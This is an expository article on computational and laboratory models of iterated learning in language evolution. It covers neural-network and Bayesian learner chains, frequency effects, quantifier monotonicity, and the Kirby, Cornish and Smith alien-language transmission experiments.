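Smith and colleagues' network has to score every possible signal, which is practical only for small languages. A later family of models uses ordinary neural networks and has a similar problem. In these models, each meaning is a row of n binary facts, and each signal is a row of n binary symbols. In a perfectly compositional language, every symbol depends on exactly one fact. With n = 3, for example, the first symbol might be the opposite of the third fact, the second a copy of the first fact, and the third the opposite of the second fact. Only 48 of the 40,320 unambiguous three-bit languages are compositional in this sense.

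In the original version, the learner trains a decoder, a network that turns signals into meanings. To speak, it needs the reverse mapping, which it gets by obversion. It calculates how likely its decoder is to read each possible signal as each possible meaning, then lists the best signal for every meaning. This takes a table with 2^(2n) entries, which is 65,536 for n = 8 and over four billion for n = 16. Bunyan and colleagues also find obversion implausible as a description of childhood, since no child imagines every possible sentence and estimates the odds for each.

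The solution from Bunyan and colleagues at the University of Bristol was to give each agent a second network, an encoder, which turns meanings into signals. The learner trains both networks on the tutor's examples, which is supervised learning because each example comes with the right answer. It also connects the two end to end to form an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. The decoder turns the encoder's signal back into a meaning, and the learner adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between this meaning and the original. This training is unsupervised because it needs only meanings, not examples from the tutor. Bunyan and colleagues compare it to a child watching what is going on and thinking about how to put it into words. The learner can then become a tutor without any further calculation.

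The autoencoder also introduces a pressure separate from the bottleneck. If an agent uses one signal for two meanings, its decoder can recover at most one of them, so the training error stays high. A degenerate language would therefore do very badly. Agents in this model never talk to each other to achieve anything, but each must be able to decode its own signals, which is enough to favor different signals for different meanings.

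With this design, chains again reached languages that scored above 0.95 for expressivity, compositionality and stability. The language never became stable if the sample was too small, and could end up ambiguous and unstructured if it was too large.

Bunyan and colleagues found that the best sample size grows linearly with n, the number of bits. The number of meanings doubles with each extra bit, so the proportion of the language that a learner has to hear falls rapidly as languages get larger. De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, used 320 examples for 16-bit meanings, about 0.5% of the 65,536 possible meanings. Linear growth is what one would expect if learners acquire pieces, because a compositional language with n two-valued features has only 2n pieces.

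### Why common words stay irregular

Most of the simulations described so far picked meanings at random with equal probability. In real languages, some meanings come up far more often than others, and the words for the common ones are often irregular. English has *am*, *were* and *are* for the common verb "to be", while the rarer "to research" is regular.

Kirby and colleagues explain this with the bottleneck, the limited number of utterances each learner hears. Learners will almost certainly hear the common meanings but will miss many rare ones. An irregular word survives only if every generation hears it, because learners who miss it will replace it with whatever the rules produce. If each learner hears 50 utterances, a meaning that makes up 10% of speech has a 99.5% chance of being heard, and an irregular word for it has about a 95% chance of surviving ten generations. A meaning that makes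 up 0.5% of speech has only a 22% chance of being heard, and an irregular word for it has about a one in three million chance of surviving ten generations.

In Kirby's 2001 simulation, the meanings were points on a two-dimensional grid, and some came up more often than others. The learners built grammars, and their language ended up less regular for frequent meanings than for infrequent ones. In this account, frequency only preserves irregular forms that already exist, and speakers don't treat common words differently. *Acquisition and Evolution of Natural Language* reports, from chains of 1,000 generations, that exceptions can also last among learners who always choose the simplest grammar.

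De Ponte and colleagues tested the idea in the Bristol model, with 30 trials of 50 generations each. When all meanings were equally frequent, expressivity, compositionality and stability reached their maximum within about 20 generations. They then ranked the 65,536 meanings in random order and made each one's frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. The most common meaning would then account for about 27 of a learner's 320 examples, while the thousandth most common would appear about once in 36 generations.

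The language as a whole still became compositional, with all three scores levelling off near 1 by about generation 30. The most common meanings took longer, approaching full compositionality later in the chain. De Ponte and colleagues suggest that learners meet these meanings often enough to memorise their words as wholes, so the words are under less pressure to fit the pattern. The simulation therefore reproduces a delay better than a lasting exception like "to be".

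The outcome was very different when they applied the skew to individual bits. The most common bit had the value 1 in half of the meanings, the next in a quarter, the next in a sixth, and so on. Stability stayed near zero throughout, and compositionality and expressivity hovered around 0.4. Learners acquired consistent symbols for the three or four most common bits, but no generation passed the whole language on to the next. De Ponte and colleagues conclude that frequency helps structure emerge only when it applies to units that learners can acquire whole.

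A mismatch between the training sample and the test may explain part of the failure more simply than the kind of unit that was frequent. With these probabilities, an average training example contains fewer than two 1s, but the test for stability covers all possible meanings, which contain eight 1s on average. Learners thus had to express meanings quite unlike anything in their sample. The test also counts a signal as correct only if all 16 symbols match, so a learner who got each symbol right three times out of four, independently, would reproduce only about one whole signal in a hundred.

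An intermediate condition supports the view that the level at which frequencies are skewed matters in some way. De Ponte and colleagues divided the 16 bits into chunks and skewed the frequencies within each chunk. When the chunks were one, two or four bits long, the most common meanings became the most compositional, the reverse of the pattern for whole meanings. This makes sense because common meanings now have common parts, and learners get more evidence about how to express a part each time it occurs in another meaning.

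## How much of the structure comes from the learner's own biases?

Very different simulated learners developed compositional languages, but modellers had designed all of these learners. Kirby himself raises the possibility that the learning procedures already contain the structure, and that a chain only brings out each learner's initial biases. He thinks the bottleneck is evidence against this, since the same learners produce different languages when they see more or less data. Still, it is hard to identify the biases of a neural network or a string-splitting procedure just by inspecting it.

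### The biases that the networks needed

Smith tried to find out how much structure comes from the learner's biases by testing every possible rule for updating the connection between a meaning part and a signal part. An observation can include both parts, only the meaning part, only the signal part, or neither, and in each case a rule can strengthen the connection, weaken it or leave it unchanged, which gives 81 rules. The two rules that maintained a compositional language through a bottleneck also built one from random words in all ten of their test runs. Both strengthen a connection when its two parts occur together and weaken it when the signal part occurs without the meaning part.

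Smith worked out that these rules make a learner prefer one-to-one mappings, in which each meaning keeps a single signal and different meanings get different signals. They also make the learner prefer linking parts of signals to parts of meanings over storing whole words.

He then looked for the one-to-one preference in six earlier models by other researchers. The five that had produced structure all discouraged synonyms and made it hard or unlikely for two meanings to share a signal. The sixth discouraged only synonyms and produced no structure. Six models that differ in many other ways are weak evidence, but the pattern is consistent with what Brighton and colleagues found: their learners had no such preference, and the language collapsed into ambiguity.

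### A learner with an explicit bias

Griffiths and Kalish, in *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, took a more general approach. Their learners follow Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. For a language h and a set of utterances d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

- P(h) is the **prior**, the probability that the learner gives to the language before hearing anything.
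- P(d | h) is the **likelihood**, the probability that a speaker of the language would produce these utterances.
- P(h | d) is the **posterior**, the probability of the language once the learner has heard the utterances.
- P(d) is the probability of hearing these utterances at all, averaged over every language in proportion to its prior.

The prior contains all of the learner's biases. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of it as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a language. They warn against equating it with innate knowledge of grammar, because limited working memory or experience outside language could also make some languages easier to learn.

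Suppose there are only two languages, A and B, and each learner hears one utterance. With probability 0.7 a speaker produces an utterance typical of their own language, and otherwise one typical of the other. Learners have a prior of 0.8 for A. When a learner hears an utterance typical of B, the posterior for A is

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

After an utterance typical of A, it is 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90.

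The learner still has to choose one language. A sampler chooses at random, with each language's chance equal to its posterior probability, so it adopts A 63% of the time after an utterance typical of B. A maximiser chooses the language with the higher posterior probability, which here is A whatever the utterance.

### Why samplers converge to the prior

Each learner's choice depends on the previous learner's language but not on any earlier one, so the sequence of languages is a Markov chain, and the probabilities of moving from one language to another describe it completely. For samplers with a prior of 0.8 for A, a learner acquires A with probability 0.82 from a speaker of A and 0.71 from a speaker of B. If the first speaker uses B, the probability of A is 0.71 in the next generation and 0.79 in the one after that, then approaches 0.80.

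The share of chains at A stops changing when it reaches the prior. Suppose the prior for A is 80%, and 800 of 1,000 separate chains are at A and 200 at B. The speakers of A produce 560 utterances typical of A and 240 typical of B, while the speakers of B produce 60 typical of A and 140 typical of B. So 620 learners hear an utterance typical of A, and 560/620 of them, or 560 learners, adopt A. The other 380 hear an utterance typical of B, and 240/380 of them, or 240 learners, adopt A. In total, 800 learners adopt A, as before.

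The general proof by Griffiths and Kalish follows the same steps. If the languages in the chains already have the prior's proportions, the probability that the next learner samples h is

sum over d of P(d) × P(h | d) = sum over d of P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

Substituting Bayes' rule for P(h | d) cancels P(d), and the probabilities of all possible data under one language add up to 1. The amount of data drops out too, so learners who hear three utterances and learners who hear three thousand end up with the same distribution of languages. With three thousand, the chain changes language less often and takes longer to reach that distribution. This holds only if the chain can eventually move from any language to any other. If languages A and B had no utterances in common and speakers never made errors, the first speaker's language would last forever.

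Griffiths and Kalish show that the result also holds in a large population where each learner hears one randomly chosen member, with the share of people speaking a language in place of its probability. The result requires all learners to have the same prior. *When extremists win* reports that when priors differ, the learners with the strongest biases often distort the outcome, so that it matches neither any individual's prior nor the average.

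Sample size matters again as soon as samplers differ, as in the two-language example. Suppose half of the samplers have no preference and the other half have a prior of 0.99 for A, so the average prior is 0.745. With one utterance per generation, A settles at about 77%. With ten, it settles at about 85%, because unbiased learners now mostly repeat what they hear, while the strongly biased ones still often switch to A.

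### Why maximisers can exaggerate a bias

With identical samplers, the bottleneck has no lasting effect. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, call this "startling" because the bottleneck had been decisive in the simulations. They trace the difference to how learners choose a language. Henry Brighton's learners, who looked for the shortest description of their data, were in effect maximisers, because minimising description length is equivalent to maximising the posterior probability.

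Here is how the two kinds of learner compare in the two-language example:

| Prior of A | Long-run share of A, samplers | Long-run share of A, maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The outcome for maximisers depends on whether the prior for A is above or below 0.7. With a prior of 0.8, a maximiser still chooses A after hearing a single utterance typical of B, so everyone speaks A from the first learner on. With a prior of 0.6, the same utterance lowers the posterior for A to 0.39, and the maximiser adopts B. These learners adopt whichever language they hear, so the chain favours neither one, despite the learners' bias towards A.

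Maximising can thus erase a weak bias as well as exaggerate it. Exaggeration is likely when the data fail to distinguish the languages. Suppose that half of all utterances are equally typical of A and B, and the rest work as before. A maximiser who hears an ambiguous utterance falls back on the prior and chooses A, however slight the preference. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, A's share then settles at 81% for any prior between 0.5 and 0.7, whereas samplers with a prior of 0.51 would speak A 51% of the time.

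The number of utterances also matters to maximisers. With a prior of 0.8 and no ambiguous utterances, the long-run share of A is:

| Utterances per generation | Samplers | Maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 85% |
| 3 | 80% | 96% |
| 10 | 80% | 76% |

The decline is uneven because a learner needs a whole number of utterances to outweigh the prior. With two utterances, both must be typical of B, and with three, all three must be, which happens less often.

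Griffiths and Kalish ran a similar comparison with four meanings and four signals. Their learners could choose among 4 compositional languages and 256 unrestricted ones, which included a copy of each compositional language. When the compositional languages shared half of the prior probability, samplers used them about half the time regardless of the sample. Maximisers used only compositional languages when they heard one or two utterances, but unrestricted languages appeared once they heard three. When the compositional languages shared only 1% of the prior, samplers rarely chose them and maximisers never did, even with a tight bottleneck, because each one's unrestricted copy was now more probable and fitted any data equally well.

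Giving half of the prior to 4 of 260 languages is a strong bias, because it makes each compositional language 64 times as probable as each unrestricted one. Dowman and colleagues used a much milder bias. In their model, each of four meanings belongs to one of four classes, much as English verbs belong to classes that form the past tense differently. Four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, with all the meanings in one class. The prior made each of these only about 1.7 times as probable as a language with every meaning in a different class. Learners were maximisers, and speakers used the wrong class 5% of the time.

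| Examples per generation | Share of fully regular languages |
|---|---|
| (Prior) | 2% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 6 | 70% |
| 3 | 84% |

So a preference too slight to notice in one learner can dominate the outcome when each generation hears few examples. But some preference is necessary. When Dowman and colleagues made all languages equally probable, no language became more common than the others.

Regularity in this model means uniform classes, such as a shared ending. If the classes were whole words, the fully regular language would be the degenerate one. The model explains how a preference for uniformity grows, but not what keeps words distinct. The 2015 model of degenerate, holistic and compositional languages addresses that question.

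Much therefore depends on whether people sample or maximise. Griffiths and Kalish note that people in many learning experiments match their choices to the probabilities, as samplers do, but consider the question unsettled for language. Natural selection might favour maximising, because a maximiser is more likely to acquire the teacher's language. In the example with a prior of 0.6, 70% of maximisers and 59% of samplers acquire it in the long run. In *Natural selection for communication favours the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Smith and Kirby added biological evolution to the two models and concluded that selection favours the conditions in which cultural transmission determines most of the structure.

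### A bias measured in neural networks

In the Bayesian models, the researchers choose the prior. Research on quantifiers (words such as "some", "most" and "few") instead tested what learners find easy before putting learners into a chain. This research concerns the meanings of single words, not how words combine, but it also examines how an individual's bias comes to affect a language.

"Most of the cats are asleep" stays true if another cat falls asleep, and "few of the cats are asleep" stays true if one wakes up. Quantifiers like these are called monotone. "An even number of" is not monotone, because each cat that falls asleep or wakes up changes whether the sentence is true. In 1981, Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that simple quantifier words in all languages are monotone or combine monotone meanings, as "exactly three" combines "at least three" and "at most three".

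Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, review the evidence that such meanings are easier to learn. In their own earlier experiment, networks learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2" over thirty training runs, and "at most 3" also had an advantage. Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) extended the comparison to a large set of computer-generated quantifiers and found that the less monotone ones were generally harder to learn. Adults showed some of the same preference in an experiment by Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026), where they learned a new word meaning "at least 3" better than one meaning "between 3 and 6" or "an even number". Adults already know quantifiers, which could have helped them, but the advantage also held for participants who had matched the new word to the wrong familiar one.

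Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021), in *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning*, then put networks into chains. Each network had one quantifier and judged whether a sentence using it was true in situations with ten objects. A new network learned from a sample of an older one's judgements. Each run had 300 generations of ten networks, and there were 20 runs for each combination of sample size and training time. The chains began with random quantifiers, which are almost never close to monotone.

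Highly monotone quantifiers became dominant when the networks had a moderate amount of training. With too much training, the networks copied their teachers accurately, so little changed. With too little, they kept their initial random behaviour, and no pattern formed. Bayesian maximisers instead fall back on their prior when they have little evidence.

In the first experiment, about 79% of the perfectly monotone quantifiers depended on one particular object and so worked like a name, as in "Anna is asleep". A network can learn this by copying a single input. Carcassi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment and shuffled the objects before each learner saw them, so that only the number of objects could carry over. The chains then settled on two kinds of quantifier. Some gave nearly the same answer in every situation, and others switched from false to true, or the reverse, around a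 certain number, like "more than four" with a fuzzy boundary. Only 22 of the 2,048 possible quantifiers that depend on number alone are monotone, about 1%, so the shuffling alone does not explain the result.

The comparison between individual learners and chains is looser here than in the Bayesian models, because the earlier tests measured speed of learning in a different type of network from the one in the chains. They show the direction of the bias but not how much the chain amplified it. Monotone quantifiers also tend to have shorter definitions, which may account for part of their advantage. In the data from Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld, however, ease of learning was a better predictor of how monotone a quantifier was than the length of its definition.

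### Does this answer the argument for innate grammar?

In *How the Poverty of the Stimulus Solves the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2002), Zuidema challenged two mathematical results that linguists had used to support innate grammar. Mark Gold had proved that no learner who hears only correct sentences can be sure of identifying every grammar in certain broad classes. However many sentences a learner has heard, they may come from an infinite language or from a finite one that contains just those sentences. Martin Nowak and colleagues had calculated that a population can share a grammar only if the number of possible grammars is small relative to the number of sentences a child hears. They inferred that an innate universal grammar must narrow the choice.

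Zuidema argued that both analyses treat every grammar as an equally likely target, even though a child's target is always a grammar that an earlier child managed to learn.

His simulated learner stores the strings it hears, replaces recurring pieces with symbols, and merges two symbols when that makes the grammar shorter. From *abcd*, *abcabcd* and *abcabcabcd* it builds a grammar that can repeat *abc* any number of times, reducing 24 symbols to 16. This learner could never acquire a language made up of just those three strings, because it always generalises. In a chain, that failure happens only once, because the next learner hears the repeating language and learns it correctly.

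Zuidema started a chain with random strings and gave each learner 30 sentences from the one before. Over 20 generations, the share of successful communication between teacher and learner rose from 0.65 to 1.0, while the number of rules fell. To prevent the language from shrinking to a few sentences, the program added random strings whenever a grammar could produce fewer than 20. In a harder version with a population of 20 and 100 sentences per learner, success stayed low until around generation 70 and then rose suddenly. The number of sentences and the set of possible grammars had not changed, so a single threshold of the kind Nowak and colleagues derived could not describe the chain both before and after the rise.

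Zuidema accepts that Gold's theorem still holds, and his learners would still fail on many grammars. But he showed that learning in a chain can succeed without anyone ruling out those grammars in advance, because they drop out of use.

Nativists can fairly reply that Zuidema's learner was built to prefer short grammars, and that this preference needs explaining. In the chain, children's guesses about sentences they have never heard match their parents' usage because the parents once guessed the same way. If children all prefer the rule that moves the larger noun phrase in a passive, the language will keep that rule, but Chomsky's followers attribute that shared preference to biology. Griffiths and Kalish add that the convergence of samplers to their prior fills a gap in the nativist account by explaining how preferences in individual minds become properties of whole languages.

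Kirby accepts that learners need a bias but thinks it can be weak and need not be specific to language. The mild prior of Dowman and colleagues amounts to expecting future events to resemble past ones, which would be useful for learning almost anything. Culbertson and Kirby's *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that weak biases may be enough to produce universals with few or no exceptions. If so, we could infer little about the strength of a constraint from finding its effect in every language.

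Evolution also gives a reason to expect weak biases. Thompson, Kirby and Smith simulated populations in which genes set each learner's prior between two types of language, and learners who shared a language with more of their peers had more offspring. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* describes each learner as having, say, 100 genes, with the proportion that favour one type of language being the prior for that type.

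Kirby reports that two populations ended with almost everyone speaking type 1 and only a very weak innate preference for it. One began able to learn only type 1, and the other began with no preference but heard slightly more type 1. Once a weak preference is enough to produce a uniform language, a stronger one brings no further benefit, and random mutation weakens it. When the modellers removed cultural transmission, strong constraints evolved.

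This argument depends on a weak bias having the same effect as a strong one, which is true of maximisers under certain conditions. Among samplers, a stronger shared bias makes the population more uniform, so selection would tend to maintain it.

The nativists are right that unbiased learners do not produce structure, and the modellers' own results support this. But the modellers have also shown that a universal property of languages is poor evidence for a strong innate constraint, and that Gold's theorem does not by itself require one. No simulation can establish whether the human bias is weak and general, as Kirby proposes. Griffiths and Kalish say that their results do not favour either explanation, and that it would help to find out how people choose between languages that all fit what they have heard.

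## What happened when people passed an invented language along a chain?

By the mid-2000s, several kinds of simulated learner had turned random words into structured languages, but nobody knew whether people would do the same. Derek Bickerton complained in 2007 that the simulations left out realistic conditions, perhaps because these were harder to program, and compared the work to "looking for your car-keys where the street-lamps are". Kirby, Cornish and Smith quote the remark in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008) and answer it by replacing the simulated learners with students.

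The language experiment adapted a method called the diffusion chain, in which one participant copies a behaviour and the next copies that participant. Frederic Bartlett had used it by 1932. In a 2006 experiment by Horner and colleagues, chimpanzees and children passed on a way of opening a puzzle box along chains of up to ten individuals. The box opened in only two ways, so the behaviour had little room to change gradually, whereas a vocabulary of 27 words can change in a vast number of ways.

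### How the experiments worked

Participants had to learn an "alien" language with names for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red, with a mark for horizontal, bouncing or spiralling movement. Each chain started with random words of two to four syllables, one for each picture.

For every participant, a program divided the 27 pairs at random into 14 to teach and 13 to hold back. The session then ran as follows:

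1. The participant saw each of the 14 pairs twice, in random order. The word appeared alone for one second and then with its picture for five.
2. A practice test asked for the words for some of the pictures.
3. After three rounds of training, a final test asked for the words for all 27 pictures, including the 13 that the participant had never seen with a word.
4. The 27 answers became the next participant's language, and the program divided them afresh.

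Each of the two experiments had four chains of ten students, 80 in total. Linguistics students could not take part because some had treated the pilot version as a puzzle to analyse (Cornish, 2011). Cornish's doctoral thesis, *Language Adapts*, gives the full data from both experiments.

The experimenters asked participants only to reproduce the alien's words as well as they could. Nobody guessed that the words came from another participant, and many did not notice that the test included new pictures. Their unawareness mattered because Kirby and colleagues wanted to know whether structure could arise without anyone designing it. In earlier experiments, pairs of people had deliberately worked out a shared code.

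### How to measure error and structure

The study used transmission error to measure how well each participant copied the language. For each picture, this is the edit distance between the participant's word and the previous participant's word, divided by the length of the longer word. Someone who learned *kamo* and wrote *katu* would score 0.5. The average over all 27 pictures is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 if the words have nothing in common.

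The structure score is based on the language's topographic similarity, which is a correlation. The program shuffled the words among the pictures 1,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the real correlation exceeds the shuffled average.

For example, every shuffle of the four-word vocabulary used earlier has a correlation of either 1 or −0.5. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the compositional vocabulary, whose correlation is 1, scores about 1.4. That is low for a perfectly regular language, because a third of all shuffles do equally well. With 27 pictures there are far more possible shuffles, so a regular language can score much higher.

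A high score shows that similar pictures have similar words, but not that the words have parts. A language with one word for all horizontal pictures and another for all bouncing ones would also score well.

### Experiment 1: fewer words, in a pattern

The languages lost words quickly. The first participants reduced the original 27 words to between 17 and 24, and the last participants in the four chains used only 2, 4, 5 and 4. The structure score rose by 5.6 on average.

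Transmission error fell substantially between the first and last generations. Kirby and colleagues report an average fall of 0.748, but this is probably a misprint. Cornish gives 0.638 for the same data and test result, and only that figure fits the standard deviation and test statistic in the published paper. By the end, two of the chains had become stable, with participants reproducing all of their predecessor's words after training on about half of the pairs.

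Having fewer words to remember cannot explain this by itself. If one word covered a black spiralling triangle and a red bouncing square, a learner would have to see it with both pictures to use it correctly. To name the unseen pictures, learners needed a pattern in the ambiguity. This is the language that one chain reached by generation 8 and kept until the end, with the same words for all three colours:

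| Movement | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | *tuge* | *tuge* | *tuge* |
| Bouncing | *tupim* | *miniku* | *tupin* |
| Spiralling | *poi* | *poi* | *poi* |

The pattern took several generations to form. By generation 4, participants used *tuge* for all horizontal pictures and only those, while the other words followed no clear rule. By generation 6, they used *poi* for most spiralling pictures, except blue and red squares and triangles. One generation later, only two exceptions remained.

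Cornish also traced individual words. *Miniku* arose when the first participant misremembered *miniki*, a random word for a horizontal blue square. By generation 4 it referred only to bouncing things, mostly triangles, and from generation 8 on it referred to bouncing circles.

A word that covers several pictures is much more likely to reach the next learner. With 14 of the 27 pictures in training, a word for a single picture has a 52% chance of appearing, and a word for three has a 90% chance. All five words in the table would appear about 72% of the time. This language was far more likely to be passed on intact than the random one, but its two perfect transmissions still needed some luck. Over many more generations, some learner would probably have missed one of the words for bouncing shapes.

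Kirby and colleagues call this pattern systematic underspecification and point out that ordinary nouns work the same way, since "dog" covers many different animals. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*, distinguish two types of structure in language: shared categories, and signals made of meaningful parts. Experiment 1 produced categories. All four chains eventually stopped distinguishing colours, and one participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens". Kirby and colleagues suggest that learners kept the distinctions that seemed most salient or most likely to have names, which would fit other evidence that people expect words to refer to shapes.

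One chain went further, ending with one word for the blue spiralling square and another for everything else. The structure score is undefined for such a language because every shuffle gives the same correlation. Cornish therefore used the chain's score from generation 8 when testing for an increase.

Experiment 1 thus confirmed with people that a language can get through a small sample by giving up distinctions, a possibility the stability formula had left out. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* cites a later experiment by Silvey, Kirby and Smith as evidence of the same loss of words. The paper also describes the languages as passing through increasingly stable intermediate stages, which a comparison of two finished languages cannot show.

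### Experiment 2: removing ambiguous words

In Experiment 2, Kirby and colleagues added an ambiguity filter between participants. If a word appeared with more than one picture in the 14 training pairs, the program kept one of those pairs at random and moved the others to the unseen set. Participants could still use the same word for several pictures in their answers, but the next participant never saw it used that way.

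Suppose someone calls all nine horizontal pictures *tuge*. Without the filter, the next participant would usually see four or five of them in training, enough to show what they have in common. With the filter, the next participant sees only one, perhaps a blue circle, and cannot tell whether *tuge* refers to the movement, the colour, the shape or all three. The five-word language from Experiment 1 would provide at most five training pairs, so the participant would have to guess the names of at least 22 pictures.

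The filter left participants with about 12 training pairs on average instead of 14. Cornish considered applying it before the random selection, which would have kept 14 pairs whenever a language had enough different words. But pictures with unique words would then have been more likely to be selected, and the same ones might have kept coming back. Replacing repeated words with new random ones would have undone changes that earlier participants had made. Asking participants to keep answering until they had 27 different words would have shown them that the task was not just copying.

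Kirby and colleagues present the filter as an artificial substitute for the need to be understood, and Kirby had used the same device in an earlier simulation. Cornish also argues that it resembles ordinary learning, because people who hear a familiar word assume they know its meaning and don't check. But people do notice when a familiar word appears with an unfamiliar object, and these participants saw every word with its picture. The filter is better understood as a rule the experimenters imposed. The next section considers what happens when other researchers change it.

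It had a clear effect on the number of different words:

| Experiment | Chain | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no filter | 1 | 27 | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| | 2 | 27 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| | 3 | 27 | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| | 4 | 27 | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| 2, filter | 1 | 27 | 23 | 21 | 16 |
| | 2 | 27 | 26 | 16 | 12 |
| | 3 | 27 | 11 | 17 | 12 |
| | 4 | 27 | 19 | 17 | 23 |

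Transmission error fell by an average of 0.427, from about 0.72 to about 0.29, so the final languages were easier to learn than the random ones but harder than those in Experiment 1. Structure rose by 6.8 on average.

In one chain, words came to have separate parts for colour, shape and movement. Here are 18 of the 27 words at generation 9:

| Picture | Black | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal square | *nereki* | *lereki* | *renana* |
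| Horizontal circle | *neheki* | *lehoki* | *reneki* |
| Horizontal triangle | *nekeki* | *lakeki* | *raheki* |
| Bouncing square | *nereplo* | *laneplo* | *replo* |
| Bouncing circle | *nehoplo* | *lahoplo* | *rehoplo* |
| Bouncing triangle | *nekiplo* | *lakiplo* | *rahoplo* |

The first letter of every word gives the colour: *n* for black, *l* for blue and *r* for red. The ending gives the movement, with *-ki* for horizontal and *-plo* for bouncing. The spiralling pictures, which the table leaves out, all have words ending in *-pilu*. All 27 words are different, so someone who knew the language could identify any picture from its word.

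Kirby and colleagues describe the language as regular apart from *renana*, which they give as the word for a bouncing red circle. Cornish's full table shows that it means a horizontal red square. Shape is also marked less regularly than their description suggests. Most words for circles contain *ho*, but so do *rahoplo* and *rahopilu*, which refer to red triangles. The words for a red bouncing circle and a red bouncing triangle differ only in one vowel, and the words for squares have no consistent middle part. The language is highly structured, but only colour and movement have word parts that a learner could rely on.

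The chain in the table was also the best of the four. Cornish found signs of compositional structure in only one other chain, which had a less regular system that lasted only from generation 4 to generation 7. Even the language in the table had dropped from 27 different words to 23 by generation 10. Doubling the amount of training in a further experiment didn't make compositional languages stable either. In most of the computer simulations, by contrast, compositional languages lasted once they had emerged, though those chains could run for hundreds or thousands of generations.

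### How the parts appeared

Cornish, Monica Tamariz and Simon Kirby reanalysed the chain with the most regular language to see when each part of a word acquired its meaning. They divided every word into a beginning, middle and end, and calculated how reliably each part predicted colour, shape or movement. To judge whether a link was stronger than chance, they compared it with the links in 10,000 random pairings of words and pictures.

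By generation 3, a word's ending reliably indicated movement. The beginning indicated colour by generation 5, and the middle indicated shape only at generation 9. The syllables themselves kept changing. At generation 4, the three endings were *-na*, *-neki* and *-pilu*, each on nine words. By generation 9, *-ki* and *-plo* had become regular endings, *-pilu* remained, and *-na* appeared only in *renana*, apparently left over from the older system.

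The sampling itself seems to have helped. In most cases, the words that a participant saw in training were more regular than the whole language they came from. A small sample is more likely to contain a pattern by chance, because it leaves out many of the words that would contradict it. A participant who applies such a pattern to the unseen pictures spreads it to more of the language. For example, in the third participant's training set, the endings were linked equally to movement and to shape. In the words they produced, that participant strengthened the link to movement and dropped the one to shape.

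In Henry Brighton's simulations, structure emerged only if speakers' new words fitted the patterns they had already found. People in the chains also built new words from familiar material. In an early generation of Experiment 1, one participant's *nepi* looks like a blend of *nemi* and *nepa*, and *lepa* and *pali* look like fragments of *lepali*. Cornish found that new words in the early generations came mainly from recombined pieces of old ones.

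However, the participants also saw each pair only six times and forgot much of what they saw. In another of Cornish's experiments, learners saw all 27 pairs and the languages still became more structured. Experiments 1 and 2 therefore cannot show how much of the change came from the missing pairs and how much from imperfect memory.

### Did the participants just rebuild English?

All the participants were fluent in English, which has many words made of reusable parts, so they may have imposed that structure on the invented language. Kirby later called this a "justifiable concern" about such experiments. The 2008 paper argues that if participants had only been imposing their own language, both experiments should have produced the same kind of structure. Instead, participants produced broad categories without the filter and words with parts when it was used.

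This comparison shows that English cannot be the whole explanation, since participants had the same background and instructions in both experiments, but English may still have played an important role. Speakers of a language with prefixes and suffixes may be quick to notice that *-plo* goes with bouncing, and the filter may only have made this habit useful. Cornish accepts that the experiments cannot separate biological biases from those acquired with a first language, and so should not be used to discover what early humans were like.

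Cornish also uses the comparison to argue against Griffiths and Kalish's proof that chains of samplers converge to their prior. The same kind of learners produced two different outcomes, which suggests that transmission adds something. But the proof assumes that each learner receives what the previous one produced, and the filter breaks this assumption by deleting some of the data. Experiment 2 therefore shows that altering the data between generations changes the outcome, which is compatible with the proof.

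### Would it happen again?

Each experiment had 40 participants, but results within a chain depend on one another, so each experiment yields only four independent results. This is enough for some conclusions. For example, every chain with the filter ended with more distinct words than any chain without it. If the filter had made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 70.

The evidence that structure increased in Experiment 2 is weaker. The result is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only increases as evidence and gives a p-value of about 0.04. That test is defensible because the researchers had predicted an increase, but a two-sided test would give about 0.09. Four chains also provide very little evidence about how often compositional languages emerge. Two of the four succeeded, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between 7% and 93%.

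One chain in each experiment came from Cornish's earlier master's project, which piloted the method. These pilot chains include the one that produced *tuge* and *poi*, and one of the two that showed compositional structure in Experiment 2. Counting pilot results can make an effect look more reliable than it is, because researchers are more likely to continue with a method whose pilot worked.

Beckner et al. (2017) reanalysed the 2008 data in *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task*, using a statistical method that does not assume steady change. They found that compositionality rose and then appeared to fall. The only explanation they could find for the fall was chance events in a small dataset.

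Cornish's account of Experiment 2 suggests how this could happen. In one chain, the structure score was significant earlier but negligible at generation 10. Random selection had left out some words that were important for working out the pattern, and the last participant remembered the rest poorly, reproducing two words perfectly when the previous three participants had averaged six. If one chain's score drops by 8 points, the average drops by 2 points across four chains but by only a third of a point across 24.

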